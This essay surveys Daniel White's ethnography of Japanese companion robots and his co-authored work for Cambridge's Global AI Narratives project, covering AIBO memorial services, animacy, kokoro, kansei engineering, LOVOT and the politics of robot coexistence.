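# Daniel White, the Global AI Narratives project and Japanese ideas about living with robots

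## Who Daniel White is and what White contributed to the project

Daniel White is a cultural anthropologist at the University of Cambridge. He studies robots with emotional abilities in Japan, along with the engineers who build them, the companies that sell them and the people who take them home. He does much of this work with Hirofumi Katsuno, an anthropologist and media scholar at Doshisha University in Kyoto. Both wrote for Global AI Narratives, a project that Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence began in 2018 to find out how different cultures imagine intelligent machines.

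Their research is of interest to people who worry about harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Much of the writing on that subject is in English, and some of its assumptions about machines may not hold elsewhere. However, White's known publications do not discuss AI safety or existential risk, so any lesson for that debate is an inference from his ethnography.

### Training and fieldwork

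White studied anthropology, religious studies and Japanese at the University of California, Santa Barbara, then Japanese literature at the University of Hawaii, and finished a doctorate in anthropology at Rice University in 2011. He taught at Hosei University in Tokyo from 2012 to 2017, then worked in Berlin as a senior researcher until December 2020, according to his Freie Universität Berlin staff profile, *Daniel White*. He became a Senior Research Associate in Cambridge's Department of Social Anthropology, the post listed in his Internet Policy Review author profile, *Daniel White*.

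White's first book, *Administering Affect*, follows the officials behind Japan's "Cool Japan" branding campaigns and its "Ambassadors of Cute". It links their management of national culture to a wider anxiety among the Japanese public, according to the speaker's biography in Simon Fraser University's *The Automaton of Affect in Japanese Robotics* (2023). "Affect" here roughly means feeling as the body registers it, before a person identifies it as a particular emotion.

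White's interest in feeling extended to machines. White and Katsuno run Model Emotion, a project that White described in 2019 as a study of "emotion modeling practices" in Japan and the UK. An engineer who wants a robot to recognise sadness needs a theory of sadness definite enough to write into software, and most psychological theories are too loose. White and Katsuno explain in *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* (2022) that engineers therefore tend to choose whichever theory is easiest to turn into numbers.

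That theory is usually Paul Ekman's. Ekman, a psychologist, held that six basic emotions show on the face in the same way in every culture. In 1978 he and Wallace Friesen published a manual that divides facial expressions into small movements. A program can use a camera to detect these movements and match the combination to an emotion. Critics such as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett object that facial expressions are a poor guide to what a person feels. Several Japanese robots were nevertheless built using Ekman's model, including SoftBank's humanoid Pepper and Sony's robot dog AIBO. White and Katsuno study what happens to ideas about emotion as theories are turned into products, and what users make of the robots.

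### Why Cambridge started Global AI Narratives

The project grew out of an earlier, narrower one. In 2017 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, launched a study of how stories about intelligent machines affect the real technology. The Centre's *AI Narratives* argues that people have imagined such machines for so long that the real ones arrive "pre-loaded with meaning". People then have hopes and fears out of proportion to what the technology can do, and these influence how governments regulate it.

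The researchers found that the English-speaking public draws on very few stories. Kanta Dihal, who ran Global AI Narratives, said in the Research Comms Podcast's *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal* that a survey of the British public found the most influential films were *The Terminator*, Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* and *I, Robot*. Dihal said Hollywood's stories also spread abroad with the technology, to places whose own ideas about intelligent machines may be much older. Dihal found the greatest contrast in Japan, where the best-known fictional machines, the boy robot Astro Boy and the robot cat Doraemon, are friendly.

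Dihal, the Centre's executive director Stephen Cave and the literary scholar Sarah Dillon set out to collect what the first study had left out, for political as well as scholarly reasons. Their founding statement, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Global AI Narratives*, starts from the premise that managing AI for everyone's benefit will take international cooperation. It argues that cooperation needs trust, which in turn needs some understanding of how other people see AI. This argument about governance would matter even if every culture's stories were poor predictions of what AI will do.

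The project worked mainly through meetings. The organisers planned ten workshops of a day or two, each in a different region, to bring together AI researchers, philosophers, artists, media scholars and anthropologists. They intended to publish a report for policymakers and the media after each workshop, and an academic book after the whole series. The grant record, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global AI Narratives*, lists $229,960 in funding from the foundation for December 2018 to July 2021, with Dihal as director. Slides by Craig and Dihal, in *Global AI Narratives*, list the workshops in Japan and Singapore first, then Africa and South America, then South Asia and China, with the book due in 2021.

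Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI* (Oxford University Press, 2023) appeared two years late and has 25 chapters arranged by region. Most of them concern fiction, art, philosophy or policy, including Stanisław Lem's philosophical writing, an Italian cyberpunk comic, Chilean science fiction and South Korean government documents. Katsuno and White had done fieldwork with people who build and own actual machines, so their contribution offers a different kind of evidence from a reading of fiction such as *Astro Boy*.

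### The Tokyo workshop of 2018

The Tokyo meeting took place at Waseda University on 12 September 2018, before the Templeton funding began. The organisers invited up to 40 people. The programme in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Global AI Narratives* (2018) begins with a session on British narratives by Dihal, Cave and Dillon. The speakers in the Japanese session were Toshie Takahashi, the Waseda professor who organised the day locally, and three people from other Japanese research institutions. A Korean session with four speakers came next, and the afternoon ended with a group exercise on "Cultural Differences between East and West about AI Images". White and Katsuno later argued against dividing the subject in that way.

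Guests from outside the humanities included officials from two Japanese ministries, an engineer from Honda, the president of the manufacturer Kawada Industries, a newspaper editorial writer and several roboticists. Hironori Kasahara, a Waseda computer scientist who was then president of the IEEE Computer Society, gave the optimistic version of the Japanese story about robots. In remarks for the workshop, Kasahara (2018) described robots with AI in Japan as friends who live with people and help them. He added that all of Waseda's robots had been safe and had obeyed the "law of robotics", a reference to Isaac Asimov's fictional rules against harming humans.

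Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on AI safety, was there too. Takahashi (2018), in *Organized the Global AI Narrative workshop with University of Cambridge @Waseda University*, called him "our special guest". His attendance at the project's first planned stop is only weak evidence that the day's discussion dealt with AI risk.

Neither White nor Katsuno appears in the workshop's published programme or on its list of main attendees. The two lists together include 32 people, and attendance was capped at 40, so White could have attended without being listed, but there is no basis for crediting him with a part in the workshop. He held his Berlin post at the time, although he spoke with Katsuno at Sophia, another Tokyo university, that same year.

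Some of the participants later wrote for the book. So Young Kim, from the Korean session, wrote the chapter on South Korea, and Graham Matthews co-wrote the one on Singapore. Katsuno and White wrote the chapter on Japan, and none of the four speakers from the Japanese session has a chapter in the book.

### What White wrote for the project

White's documented contribution is co-writing two of the 25 chapters. Chapter 2, "The Meanings of AI", compares what artificial intelligence means in different languages. White is the last of its seven authors, who are listed alphabetically. In the references to their 2022 article, White and Katsuno list one section of the chapter, "AI in Japanese", as their joint work, with Katsuno's name first. The section discusses how Japanese words for intelligence and mind cover the heart as well as the brain.

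Chapter 19, "Engineering Robots with Heart in Japan", is about how emotion became a mark of Japanese robotics and whose interests that serves. Katsuno is again the first author and White the second. Cave and Dihal published it open access, along with two other chapters. Katsuno presented the chapter at the book's launch in April 2023, according to the announcement, *Book launch and Discussion* (2023). White contributed to the project but did not lead it or edit its book, and his work on the Japanese material was co-written, usually with Katsuno as first author.

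White and Katsuno also credit the Leverhulme Centre, their universities and a Japanese research grant for financial support in the acknowledgments of their 2022 article. The amount and terms of the Centre's support are not public, and the support does not in itself make either of them a member of its staff.

It is unclear whether White ever held a formal post at the Centre. His biographies from Berlin, *Internet Policy Review* and Simon Fraser University do not mention one, and those that give a department for his Cambridge affiliation list Social Anthropology. The same is true of the speaker list in NIRA's *Report on the Workshop Discursive and Material Dimensions of the Digital Transformation* (2024), which covers a September 2023 meeting in Tokyo. Kerry McInerney, who spoke in the same session as White, did describe working at the Centre.

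The talks at that 2023 meeting also give a fair idea of how far White's subject is from AI safety. Hirotaka Osawa, an engineer at Keio University, and the writer Yashima Yugen gave a joint talk on science fiction and the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Later that day, White spoke about how robots and AI came to have separate histories in Japan, and about the emotional data that companion robots now collect from their owners.

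### What ethnography can and cannot show

White's evidence comes mostly from ethnography, the main method of cultural anthropology. An ethnographer spends long periods with a group of people, joins in what they do, talks to them repeatedly, and takes notes on all of it, including things nobody would think to mention in an interview. *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno 2021) opens at a rural Buddhist temple in early spring 2018, where the priest Ōi Bungen is conducting a memorial service for 109 pet robots. In *The Future of LOVOT*, White describes an event for fans of LOVOT, a furry robot on wheels, 43 centimetres tall, that the company Groove X designed to seek out and offer affection. A fan named Aya told White that she was waiting for a future in which humans coexist with robots, and urged him to pick one up.

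Work like this turns up facts that a company's advertising leaves out. White and Katsuno, writing in 2022, had learned from Groove X's staff that the company had not yet activated LOVOT's function for recording facial expressions that signal different emotions. Customers could easily assume that the robot read their moods, since it had the equipment to record these expressions, but any feelings owners had for their robots at that point did not depend on this function.

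The researcher's own reactions also count as evidence. *Love X Robot*, White's 2021 conference paper on fieldwork at Groove X, describes moments when anthropologist and engineer felt differently, whereas anthropologists more often write about coming to share their hosts' feelings. Such a mismatch suggests that the robot's appeal depends partly on who is holding it. This is hard to check, because another anthropologist in the same room might have been charmed or bored and written a different paper.

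A handful of long conversations can refute a universal claim. The memorial service, for example, is enough to put in doubt the claim that people everywhere regard a machine as only a tool, regardless of how many Japanese people would attend one. But a few conversations can't show what Japanese people in general think. Aya had come to an event for LOVOT fans, a priest who holds services for robot dogs is unlikely to be typical of priests, and the engineers at Groove X earn their living from the idea that people can love a robot. More interviews with the same sorts of people would not correct for this. Gray (2026), in a thesis that thanks White among others, did fieldwork in the spring of 2025 with researchers at a Waseda robotics laboratory and with founders and executives in the industry, who also have a stake in robots.

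Finding out how common an attitude is requires surveys, sales figures, or records of what institutions buy. Some of this evidence conflicts with the picture of Japan as a robot-loving nation. At the 2023 meeting that NIRA reported, James Wright of Queen Mary University of London said that Japanese care providers had not widely adopted robotic devices for the elderly, despite heavy investment. He also said the public had been lukewarm about the government's plans for "cybernetic avatars", technological stand-ins meant to free people from the limits of body and place. White opened his own talk by agreeing that the gap between fantasy and practical use was significant.

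White and Katsuno are mostly careful about the scope of their claims. During fieldwork, they noticed that some researchers in kansei engineering, a Japanese design method that turns people's feelings about products into design features, contrasted a Japanese concern with the heart with Western rationality. This is evidence of how some engineers describe their country, but it doesn't establish whether the description is accurate. White and Katsuno add that people can also use the word *kansei* for nationalist purposes.

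## Animacy: what it means to treat a robot as alive

### The memorial service

White watched the service in April 2018 at Kōfukuji, a 450-year-old temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo. The robots on the altar were AIBOs, which Sony introduced in 1999 and discontinued in 2006. In their 2021 article on the service, White and Katsuno write that the priest, Ōi, chanted from the Lotus Sutra before about fifty people, then moved along the rows waving prayer beads to free the robots' spirits from their mechanical bodies. He also read a prayer of his own and talked informally to the guests. A small humanoid robot called Palro recited the closing sutra, assisted by two robot dogs.

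A news agency report, CGTN's *Robot dogs mourned at funeral in Japan*, puts the number of robots at 114, not 109, and quotes letters from owners. One owner was relieved that someone would pray for the robot. Another had been close to tears over the decision to say goodbye and asked that the robot help other AIBOs.

When Sony discontinued AIBO, it also stopped repairing the robots, so a former employee, Norimatsu Nobuyuki, started a repair company called A-FUN. Its staff call a repair "surgery" and take the parts from other AIBOs, which they call "organ donors". Some owners found it hard to give up a robot they considered family, so Norimatsu asked Ōi, whom he had heard on local radio, to hold a funeral service for the robots. According to National Geographic's *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs*, the first took place in 2015 for 17 robots, and the April 2018 service brought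 the total to about 800. Tags on the robots give their names and their owners' names. After each funeral, A-FUN's employees, who outnumber the owners present, pack the robots into boxes and send them to the service centre for their parts.

Japanese priests have held services for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603, and there are similar rites for dolls. But Ōi insisted that no other priest held a service like his.

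### Animacy, animism and pretending

People at the service treated the robots as alive in some respects and as a source of spare parts in others. White and Katsuno argue that animacy, the quality of seeming alive, depends on a capacity people develop by dealing with particular objects, and that it changes with technology and with what companies sell.

Ōi is their main example. His teachers taught him that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all have Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment, but he said he had never understood this until AIBO made him feel it. He called this *jikkan*, knowing something by feeling it in the body. When the anthropologists pressed him to explain how a robot dog had done this, he answered "divine mercy", using the English words.

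A robot can seem animate to someone who is not an animist. In *Animism*, Swancutt (2019) defines animism as a way of relating to the world that involves attributing sentience to other beings, which may include cars, robots and computers. It is hard to say whether AIBO's owners fit this definition. Many felt that their robot had a personality, a spirit or a heart, but the anthropologist Fabio Gygi reports in *Robot Companions* (2018) that owners at AIBO gatherings found it an "enigmatic existence" and did not regard it as actually alive.

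Treating a robot as alive is also different from claiming that it is conscious. Ōi said he had learned that everything has consciousness, but that includes a mountain as much as a robot, so it is not a claim about AIBO's software. Some people like robots because they assume robots have no mind. Gygi describes a disabled visitor to an event who wept with joy because an android called ASUNA kept looking at them. The visitor felt hurt when people looked away and worried about what people were thinking when they stared, but the android had no hidden opinions to worry about.

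It is harder to rule out that owners are pretending, like a child who feeds a doll knowing it cannot eat. White and Katsuno think Ōi and others went beyond acting "as if" AIBO were alive, because they left open the possibility that it was. The prayer's wording supports this, since the Japanese phrase for AIBO's spirit leaves open whether the spirit is there. But Matsunaga, a media technology consultant and early buyer of companion robots, gave a simpler reason for thinking that possessions have spirit: "it's because I want to think so". That is close to deciding to pretend, and owners probably differ in where play ends and belief begins.

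### How Sony built a sense of life

AIBO's engineers set out to produce this response. They called their goal *seimeikan*, or "sense of life", and thought the robot had to move realistically and also be surprising and fun. Fujita Masahiro, a leading AI expert on the project, hoped that robot entertainment would bring breakthroughs in AI as well as sales.

Sony's engineers rewrote two of Asimov's three laws of robotics. In Asimov's version, a robot may not harm a human, must obey humans unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either duty. The engineers kept the rule against harm but replaced obedience with a duty to attend to and love the owner. They replaced self-protection with a duty to listen to the owner's "sloppy talk" but sometimes say "nasty things" in return. The rules read more like notes on a pet's character than a safety specification, since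 a pet that always obeyed would be dull. White and Katsuno take them from the anthropologist Kubo's *Technology as Mediation* (2010).

Gygi explains why a robot can seem more alive when a fault makes it look a little disobedient. At an owners' meeting in a community centre, an AIBO walked up to a paper screen, stopped, looked around and pushed its head through. The developers would have blamed a sensor that failed to register the paper. The owner ran to free the robot and attributed the accident to its mischievous personality. AIBO also ignored some people's command to shake hands because the pitch of their voices did not trigger its voice recognition, so it seemed to dislike them.

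The engineers combined the emotion model based on Ekman's work with software that let AIBO learn as it passed through four life stages, from infancy to adulthood. Each robot's personality would depend on its surroundings and its owner. The engineers also considered programming AIBO to die, but decided this was a bad idea for an entertainment robot. When the robots' bodies broke down, owners treated this as death.

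AIBO owners surprised Sony in other ways too. The first 5,000 robots in Japan sold out in twenty minutes. Sony had in mind male technophiles in their thirties, but women in their fifties and older bought them as well. Owners dressed their AIBOs in clothes, which got stuck in the moving joints, White and Patrick Galbraith wrote in Anthropology News in 2019.

### From a puzzle to a feeling

Researchers usually treat a living robot as a contradiction that needs explaining. A common explanation is that the Japanese have inherited a belief in spirits that live in objects. Another is that engineers have reproduced signs of life that anyone would respond to.

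At first, White and Katsuno interrupted the priests they were visiting and tried to straighten out inconsistencies that the priests enjoyed. Gotō Tenshō, the head monk of Kōdaiji temple in Kyoto, had helped to install an android version of Kannon, a Buddhist figure of compassion. He and his colleagues liked to say, usually with a chuckle, that nothing could express Buddhist teaching better than a robot with no attachment to a body. After many hours of such conversations over a year, the anthropologists stopped trying to win the argument. They concluded that these people treated the question of whether a robot was alive as a game, and that answering it would have spoiled the fun.

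They concluded from this that Ōi can't simply have inherited the feeling of animacy as a Japanese Buddhist, because he had to learn it from a particular product. Companies also cultivate the feeling, and build what they learn from owners into later robots. Fujimoto Yoshihide, who works on the aibo that Sony launched in 2018, calls a sense of life the key to finding out which robots can join a family. A former Sony executive said at that year's service that the old model's lasting popularity was one reason for the relaunch. Norimatsu also gives the services some credit, although he organises them and has an interest in saying so.

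White and Katsuno argue convincingly that animacy changes, but less convincingly that inherited belief matters little. People can learn a feeling from a new gadget more easily because of what parents, priests and cartoons taught them earlier. Ukai, a Buddhist priest who has attended the AIBO services, told White and Katsuno he believed that inanimate objects such as cars and sewing needles have spirit. Most of the detailed evidence of learning comes from Ōi, whose reading at the time included books on quantum theory and big data.

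### The critics of "Japanese animism"

The religious explanation is also popular well outside universities. Discover's *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity*, for instance, includes the claim that Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, views stones and other inanimate objects as having a soul or consciousness.

Gygi objects that scholars of Japanese "techno-animism" are describing a belief about what other people believe. Historians know very little about early Shinto, and Gygi traces the idea that it was a gentle nature religion to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s. Factories consecrated their new robots in the early 1980s and dropped the ceremonies once robots became common, which is hard to reconcile with a deep belief in robot spirits. Gygi also thinks the techno-animism story is useful to the government, which brands Japan as a robot kingdom and has funded nursing robots that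 could replace foreign nurses.

The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson has been on both sides of this dispute. Gygi quotes a 2010 article in which she called robots "living things within the Shinto universe". In her 2018 book, *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, she looks more critically at how roboticists use such ideas. She told White in an interview that roboticists' religious outlooks do not seem to affect how they work together in the laboratory, and she gave more weight to the governments and companies that pay for robots. Jolyon Thomas, a scholar of religion, points out that "animism" and "animation" share a root but do not do the same thing.

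White and Katsuno accept these criticisms of the national story but argue that such criticism can leave out what owners feel. They say anthropologists can study this feeling through the design and sale of robots without endorsing the story. Their view is close to that of Gygi, who argues that Buddhist priests have long had techniques for giving a statue presence, such as a ceremony to open its eyes, and that roboticists have their own.

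If animacy comes from technique and practice, it should appear wherever people live with lifelike machines. In *Animating Action*, a book due at the end of December, Frumer, Rots and Thomas (2026) argue that practices of animation are universal and that the methods vary with time and place.

### Ōi's prayer

Ōi himself was attached to the national story. He wrote his own prayer for the second service, in 2015, although priests of his Nichiren school normally use set verses. The prayer begins with the industrial revolution and Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, a mid-twentieth-century theory of control and communication in animals and machines. It then lists dynamite, radium and the benzene ring as discoveries that at first seemed to benefit people but later made them suffer.

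In the prayer, Ōi calls technology a scalar, a quantity with a size but no direction. Ōi says people turn it into a vector, which can point towards good or harm, and that a bad choice would lead humanity into crisis. Ōi then denies any difference between animate and inanimate things, and declares that "this sensibility particular to Japanese can save contemporary civilization".

Much of the prayer's material is European or American, and Ōi credits AIBO with teaching him the sensibility, despite his Japanese upbringing and Buddhist training. White and Katsuno observe that many people who talk about animacy in Japan, including Ōi, take some satisfaction in calling it uniquely Japanese.

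Sony designed AIBO to make people fond of it, so the robot was hardly neutral even before an owner switched it on. Robertson told White that technology and robotics "are not neutral fields", because their design involves values as well as engineering.

### Does the question of mind have to come first?

White and Katsuno do not apply their findings to the moral status of AI, but the service is relevant to a common assumption in English-language debate that we must settle whether a machine has a mind before deciding how to treat it. In *From Interiority to Interaction*, Tamura (2025) uses the term "interiority trap" for a similar assumption, that care, ritual or communication requires a mind behind the act. Drawing on Gygi's account of AIBO, Tamura argues that machines become persons through the way people interact with them.

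This seems to be an accurate description of what people do. Owners and A-FUN's staff found a decent way to dispose of broken robots without first establishing whether the robots had minds. They had other reasons to take care, above all the owners' grief. People treat a human corpse with respect for similar reasons. Anyone who waits for a theory of consciousness before making rules about AI companions may find that customs have already formed.

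But the service dealt with an easy case, because the robots no longer worked and a mistake about their inner lives would probably have done little harm. Whether it is wrong to delete a working AI system, or to make it work without rest, depends much more on whether it can suffer. If it can, a respectful ceremony would not make up for the harm. And if personhood came only from interaction, a machine that suffered but had no face or voice would get no protection. People can therefore decide some questions about treatment without a theory of machine minds, but probably not the most serious ones.

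### Charm and manipulation

When engineers make a robot seem alive in order to sell it, that impression is poor evidence that the robot has a mind. An owner can learn something about a real dog from its whine, but Sony's engineers chose AIBO's behaviour for its charm, and the robot could have behaved the same way whether or not it felt anything.

White and Katsuno warn that companies may turn consumers' care for robots against them, for example by collecting private data about their emotions. White and Galbraith, in Anthropology News, had already placed such products "on a knife-edge between mystique and manipulation". One of their examples is Gatebox, a glass capsule containing a projection of an affectionate animated woman. It cost about $1,300, plus a "cohabitation fee" of about $13 a month. The head of Sony's robotics business has suggested that the "essence" of the new aibo is on servers,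 so an owner's attachment may depend on a service Sony controls.

White and Katsuno think that critics who see only manipulation miss how thoughtful the owners' pleasure can be. The same robot can manipulate its owners and give them this kind of pleasure. Ōi knew that AIBO was a simulation, but a customer who understands how a product works can still pay too much for it or tell it too much.

Recent work on chatbots suggests how such harm might come about. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) list possible causes that include commercial incentives, systems that companies optimise for engagement, and "designing for believability", which gets users to suspend disbelief about an AI's emotions and desires. The harms they consider include deception and a loss of autonomy, though they present the causal links as hypotheses that still need testing. They quote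 a user of the chatbot Replika who knew it was a program but still felt responsible for it, and worried about what would become of it if their conversations ended, "Sentient being or not".

AIBO's owners had already faced two of the problems that Knox and colleagues analyse. A company can withdraw a companion that people love, as Sony did in 2006, and a relationship with a machine has no natural end. A-FUN responded to the withdrawal by repairing robots, and Ōi's services gave owners a way to end the relationship.

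Knox and colleagues also examine the protectiveness people can feel toward AI companions. This may matter for AI risk, because people could be reluctant to shut down a system they feel protective of, even when it is dangerous. Attachment does not always have that effect. AIBO's owners thought of the robots as family and still gave them up for parts, although by then the robots had stopped working.

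## Kokoro and coexistence: machines with heart as members of society

### Words for intelligence and mind

*Kokoro* is an ordinary Japanese word for heart, mind and feeling together, and engineers in Japan have long talked about building robots with it. Owners talk this way too. Gray (2026), in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, asked an older man in Tokyo whether his LOVOT, Sakura, had a heart or soul. "I feel it," he said, then explained that it was a heart "created by the computer".

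White and Katsuno think this vocabulary influenced how AI developed in Japan. They argue that *chinō*, the word for intelligence, and *kokoro*, the word for mind, both suggest the heart as well as the brain. When scientific writing on AI began to reach Japan in the 1960s, researchers there already connected making a machine intelligent with giving it emotions. These researchers thought emotion happened in a body, so an intelligent machine would need a body too. White and Katsuno say this is why Japanese AI research has relied on ideas of "embodied intelligence" and has often involved building humanoid robots.

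English-speaking AI researchers focused first on thought. Alan Turing's 1950 paper on computing machinery gave them a lasting habit of judging a machine's intelligence by whether it could think. The term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy and colleagues introduced in their proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, kept attention on cognition. Rosalind Picard and Marvin Minsky published books on emotion and machines in 1997 and 2006, respectively, but other researchers at first saw their views as marginal.

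The argument from vocabulary is suggestive, but it works better for *kokoro*, whose written character means "heart", than for *chinō*, whose two characters mean "knowing" and "ability". Some Japanese scientists also distinguish heart from intellect. Nagao, a professor emeritus at Kyoto University, divides the brain's functions into intellectual, mental and spiritual ones, and identifies *kokoro* only with the mental functions. These include emotion, compassion, intention, decision-making and motivation, but not reasoning from knowledge.

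Commerce probably mattered as well, since a toy maker could see the appeal of a robot with moods without having a theory of intelligence. Katsuno and White (2022), in *Haptic Creatures*, trace today's companion robots partly to the toys and virtual pets of the late 1990s, from which companies learned what people would grow fond of. In 2000 Sega Toys gave its robot dog Poochi a "heart circuit" (*kokoro kairo*), a program that cycled it through good and bad moods. Petting or talking to the dog changed the cycle.

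### Detecting feelings and producing them

Japanese researchers were working on robot emotion about a decade before Picard gave the subject an English name. In the 1980s the games company Namco sponsored a project on "the world of emotional robots", and a book on it came out in 1985. According to White and Katsuno, the project tried to define how emotion should figure in relationships between humans and robots.

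Picard's 1995 paper set out three aims for affective computing: computers should recognise human emotion, express emotion and, in some sense, "have" it. These are all abilities of the machine, whereas the Namco project was concerned with a relationship, which can go well or badly even if the robot recognises and feels nothing. One sponsored project and one technical paper are too little evidence for a theory of two civilisations, but the difference in emphasis appears again in later work.

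Products based on affective computing mostly detect feelings. Picard's company Empatica makes wristbands that estimate anxiety from signs such as heart rate and skin conductance. Affectiva, which came out of Picard's laboratory, sells advertisers software that analyses viewers' faces. Another company's system, tested at European Union borders, used small gestures to judge whether travellers were lying. The designers of all three assume that a person is already in some emotional or mental state and that a machine can identify it.

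Kansei engineering starts with the product. Nagamachi Mitsuo of Hiroshima University began it in 1970 as a programme of "emotional engineering" and gave it its present name in 1988. Researchers in the field thought mass production had relied too much on the idea of a uniform human body and wanted to design for people's different sensibilities. In 2005 a committee of the Science Council of Japan went much further, defining *kansei* as an ability to relate to other people and the environment and calling it "the basic human capacity to shape society".

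Kansei engineering and affective computing differ more in purpose than in technique. Japanese researchers in the 1990s built devices that measured stress from hormones in saliva and from skin temperature, as affective computing researchers might. But kansei engineers wanted to use such measurements to make products that gave people comfort and pleasure. An engineer in Picard's tradition would consider a robot that mistakes its owner's sadness for anger a failure, while a kansei engineer could be satisfied if holding the robot made the owner feel better.

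LOVOT combines the two approaches. Its camera and its still-inactive function for reading facial expressions come from work on basic emotions. Its soft fur, its warmth and a nose that vibrates when pressed are closer to kansei engineering. LOVOT won the grand prize in the Japan Society of Kansei Engineering's "Cute Kansei Design Award" in 2019. The robot also ranks people by how much affection they show it.

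Hayashi Kaname, who founded Groove X, had worked on the humanoid Pepper and wanted to build something that resembled neither a person nor a familiar animal, so his engineers had no original to copy. According to White, they tried out dozens of versions of the eyes, voice and body on themselves until most of the staff found the robot endearing enough.

A robot can comfort people without any model of their emotions. Qoobo, from the company Yukai Engineering, is a furry, headless cushion with a tail that moves according to how hard and how fast someone strokes it. Katsuno showed one to 20 people at a university workshop in June 2019, and a student named Gotō Kaori, who was keen to take it home, lived with it for about three months. Katsuno and White chose her account partly because it was so evocative. Kaori told them that she had sometimes talked to Apple's voice assistant Siri when she was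 lonely, but an unexpected answer would remind her that it was a program. Qoobo does not speak, so it could not remind her in that way, and she found herself reaching for it after losing a video game. Even so, she decided within about a week that it could not replace a pet, because it never came to her.

### Heart as a mark of national difference

Katsuno and White's chapter on robots with heart in *Imagining AI* is subtitled "The Politics of Cultural Difference in Artificial Emotional Intelligence". According to Gray, they argue that Japanese robotics has put heart rather than cognition at its centre, and that this makes the engineering itself "a political practice of cultural difference-making". On this view, an engineer who gives a robot *kokoro* is also helping to show what sets Japan apart.

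In a 2022 article, White and Katsuno write that the humanoid robot with heart has long stood for Japan's distinctive contribution to technology, and that foreign scholars repeat the idea as readily as Japanese roboticists do. Some of the academics who founded kansei engineering left the word *kansei* untranslated in English, which disappointed colleagues who thought this made Japan look exotic. Yet *kansei* was originally a translation of the English "sensibility" and the German *Sinnlichkeit*, a term that Japanese scholars took mainly from Kant's theory of knowledge.

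A difference that people have deliberately cultivated can still be real. If companies, professional societies and government programmes reward robots with heart, engineers will build more of them, whatever the origins of the idea. But it would be a mistake to take the slogan as neutral evidence of how Japanese people see machines. Someone who cites Japan's gentler idea of AI in an argument about risk may be repeating a company's sales pitch or a government's branding. (The general problem with contrasting East and West is a separate matter.)

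### An android that preaches

Kōdaiji, the Kyoto temple whose monks enjoyed joking about a robot's lack of attachment to its body, applied the idea of a machine with heart to religion. In March 2019 it unveiled its android Kannon, Mindar, which it developed with Ishiguro Hiroshi, a roboticist at Osaka University. Mindar delivers sermons on the Heart Sutra, a short Buddhist text. Baffelli (2021) reports in *The Android and the Fax* that some visitors cried during the sermons and others thought a robot should not preach in a temple.

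In *Modelling emotion, perfecting heart*, White and Katsuno (2023) call Mindar a "technology of affect", because its makers designed it to act on visitors' feelings. They argue that such machines can "disassemble" the associations people have learned between artificial agents and particular emotions. For example, a visitor who has seen androids only in films might expect to feel uneasy but be moved instead.

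The temple's plans for Mindar are more ambitious than anything Groove X promises for LOVOT. A text from Kodaiji suggests that androids, free of physical limits, "could continue indefinitely" to find better ways of guiding people. The temple's priest expects Mindar to keep evolving until its knowledge is endless. A machine that improves without limit and guides what people value would alarm people who worry about AI risk. The temple can welcome such a machine because it presents Mindar as compassion in bodily form, and so takes its good intentions for granted. People who worry about AI risk want to know whether engineers can give a very capable machine good intentions and check that they have succeeded.

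### Who wants robots in society

Hayashi uses *kyōzon*, the Japanese word for coexistence, to mean that robots would count as members of society and that people would owe them some consideration. White wrote in a 2023 essay for Anthropology News that Groove X had begun to connect this idea with diversity. Its publicity for a new LOVOT in 2022 applied the Japanese word for diversity to all living things, in a way that could include the robot. Hayashi had told an industry audience in 2020 that "ultimate diversity leads to peace." He said that diversity used to refer to skin colour and gender, but that in future the border between living and nonliving things might disappear.

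The legal scholar Inatani Tatsuhiko approaches coexistence through a practical problem, the lack of a uniform law for relations between people and AI. He doubts that philosophical debate about the nature of humans and machines will provide one. He would first ask what kind of society people want and then assign legal responsibility to suit it, treating life with machines as an open-ended experiment.

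Some owners and fans want coexistence too, on a smaller scale. Aya, the LOVOT fan, told White that in future one or two people in ten might have relationships with things like LOVOT, and that this would be their own choice. Gray describes Robot Friendly, a grassroots scheme whose founder, Ota Tomomi, has lived with a Pepper since 2014. Owners often stay at home for fear that other customers will complain, so cafés, hotels and shops that accept robots put a blue sticker on the door.

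The Japanese government has a more ambitious vision of coexistence. One goal of its Moonshot research programme is to have robots by 2050 that learn on their own, "evolve in intelligence" and act alongside people. Some researchers share this outlook. *A Feel for Technology* (2026), based on fieldwork in Japanese university laboratories since 2011, identifies a "symbiotic ethic" among people who design interfaces between humans and technology. Many of the people who most influence these visions sell or research robots. Gray notes that the official visions largely leave out elderly care workers, the people they look after and factory workers affected by automation.

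White worries most that society may welcome robots at the expense of other people. Japan restricts immigration, and its government has preferred to address the shortage of carers with technology rather than more visas for foreign workers. White cites ethnographers who think that official support for care robots gives the machines more rights than potential migrant carers, particularly those from Southeast Asia. Others expect the robots to take over skilled parts of the migrants' work. In a care home that James Wright studied, staff still had to operate Pepper, and Wright argues that care robots displace direct contact between people. Robots may not replace many carers soon, since Japanese care providers have been slow to adopt them. But a government could use the promise of robots to justify admitting fewer migrants, even if the robots did not work well.

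Hayashi answers that LOVOT strengthens people's capacity to love, which can extend beyond humans and animals. This may be true of some owners, but it doesn't help a carer who cannot get a visa. Jennifer Robertson also told White that roboticists, most of whom are men, build existing ideas about gender into their machines. A society could therefore admit robots in the name of diversity without changing much.

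Even within a family it can be hard to say who benefits. Groove X's staff gave White the example of an elderly parent who lives alone with a LOVOT. The robot logs when the parent picks it up and for how long, and a son or daughter can check the record on a phone. This could reassure everyone involved, but it could also make it easier for the son or daughter to put off a visit.

### Does intelligence need a heart?

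In discussions of AI risk, intelligence usually means the capacity to reach goals, which a system could have without feelings or a body. Much of the case for concern depends on this separation, because if a machine can become very capable without becoming compassionate, its capability doesn't guarantee that it will treat people well.

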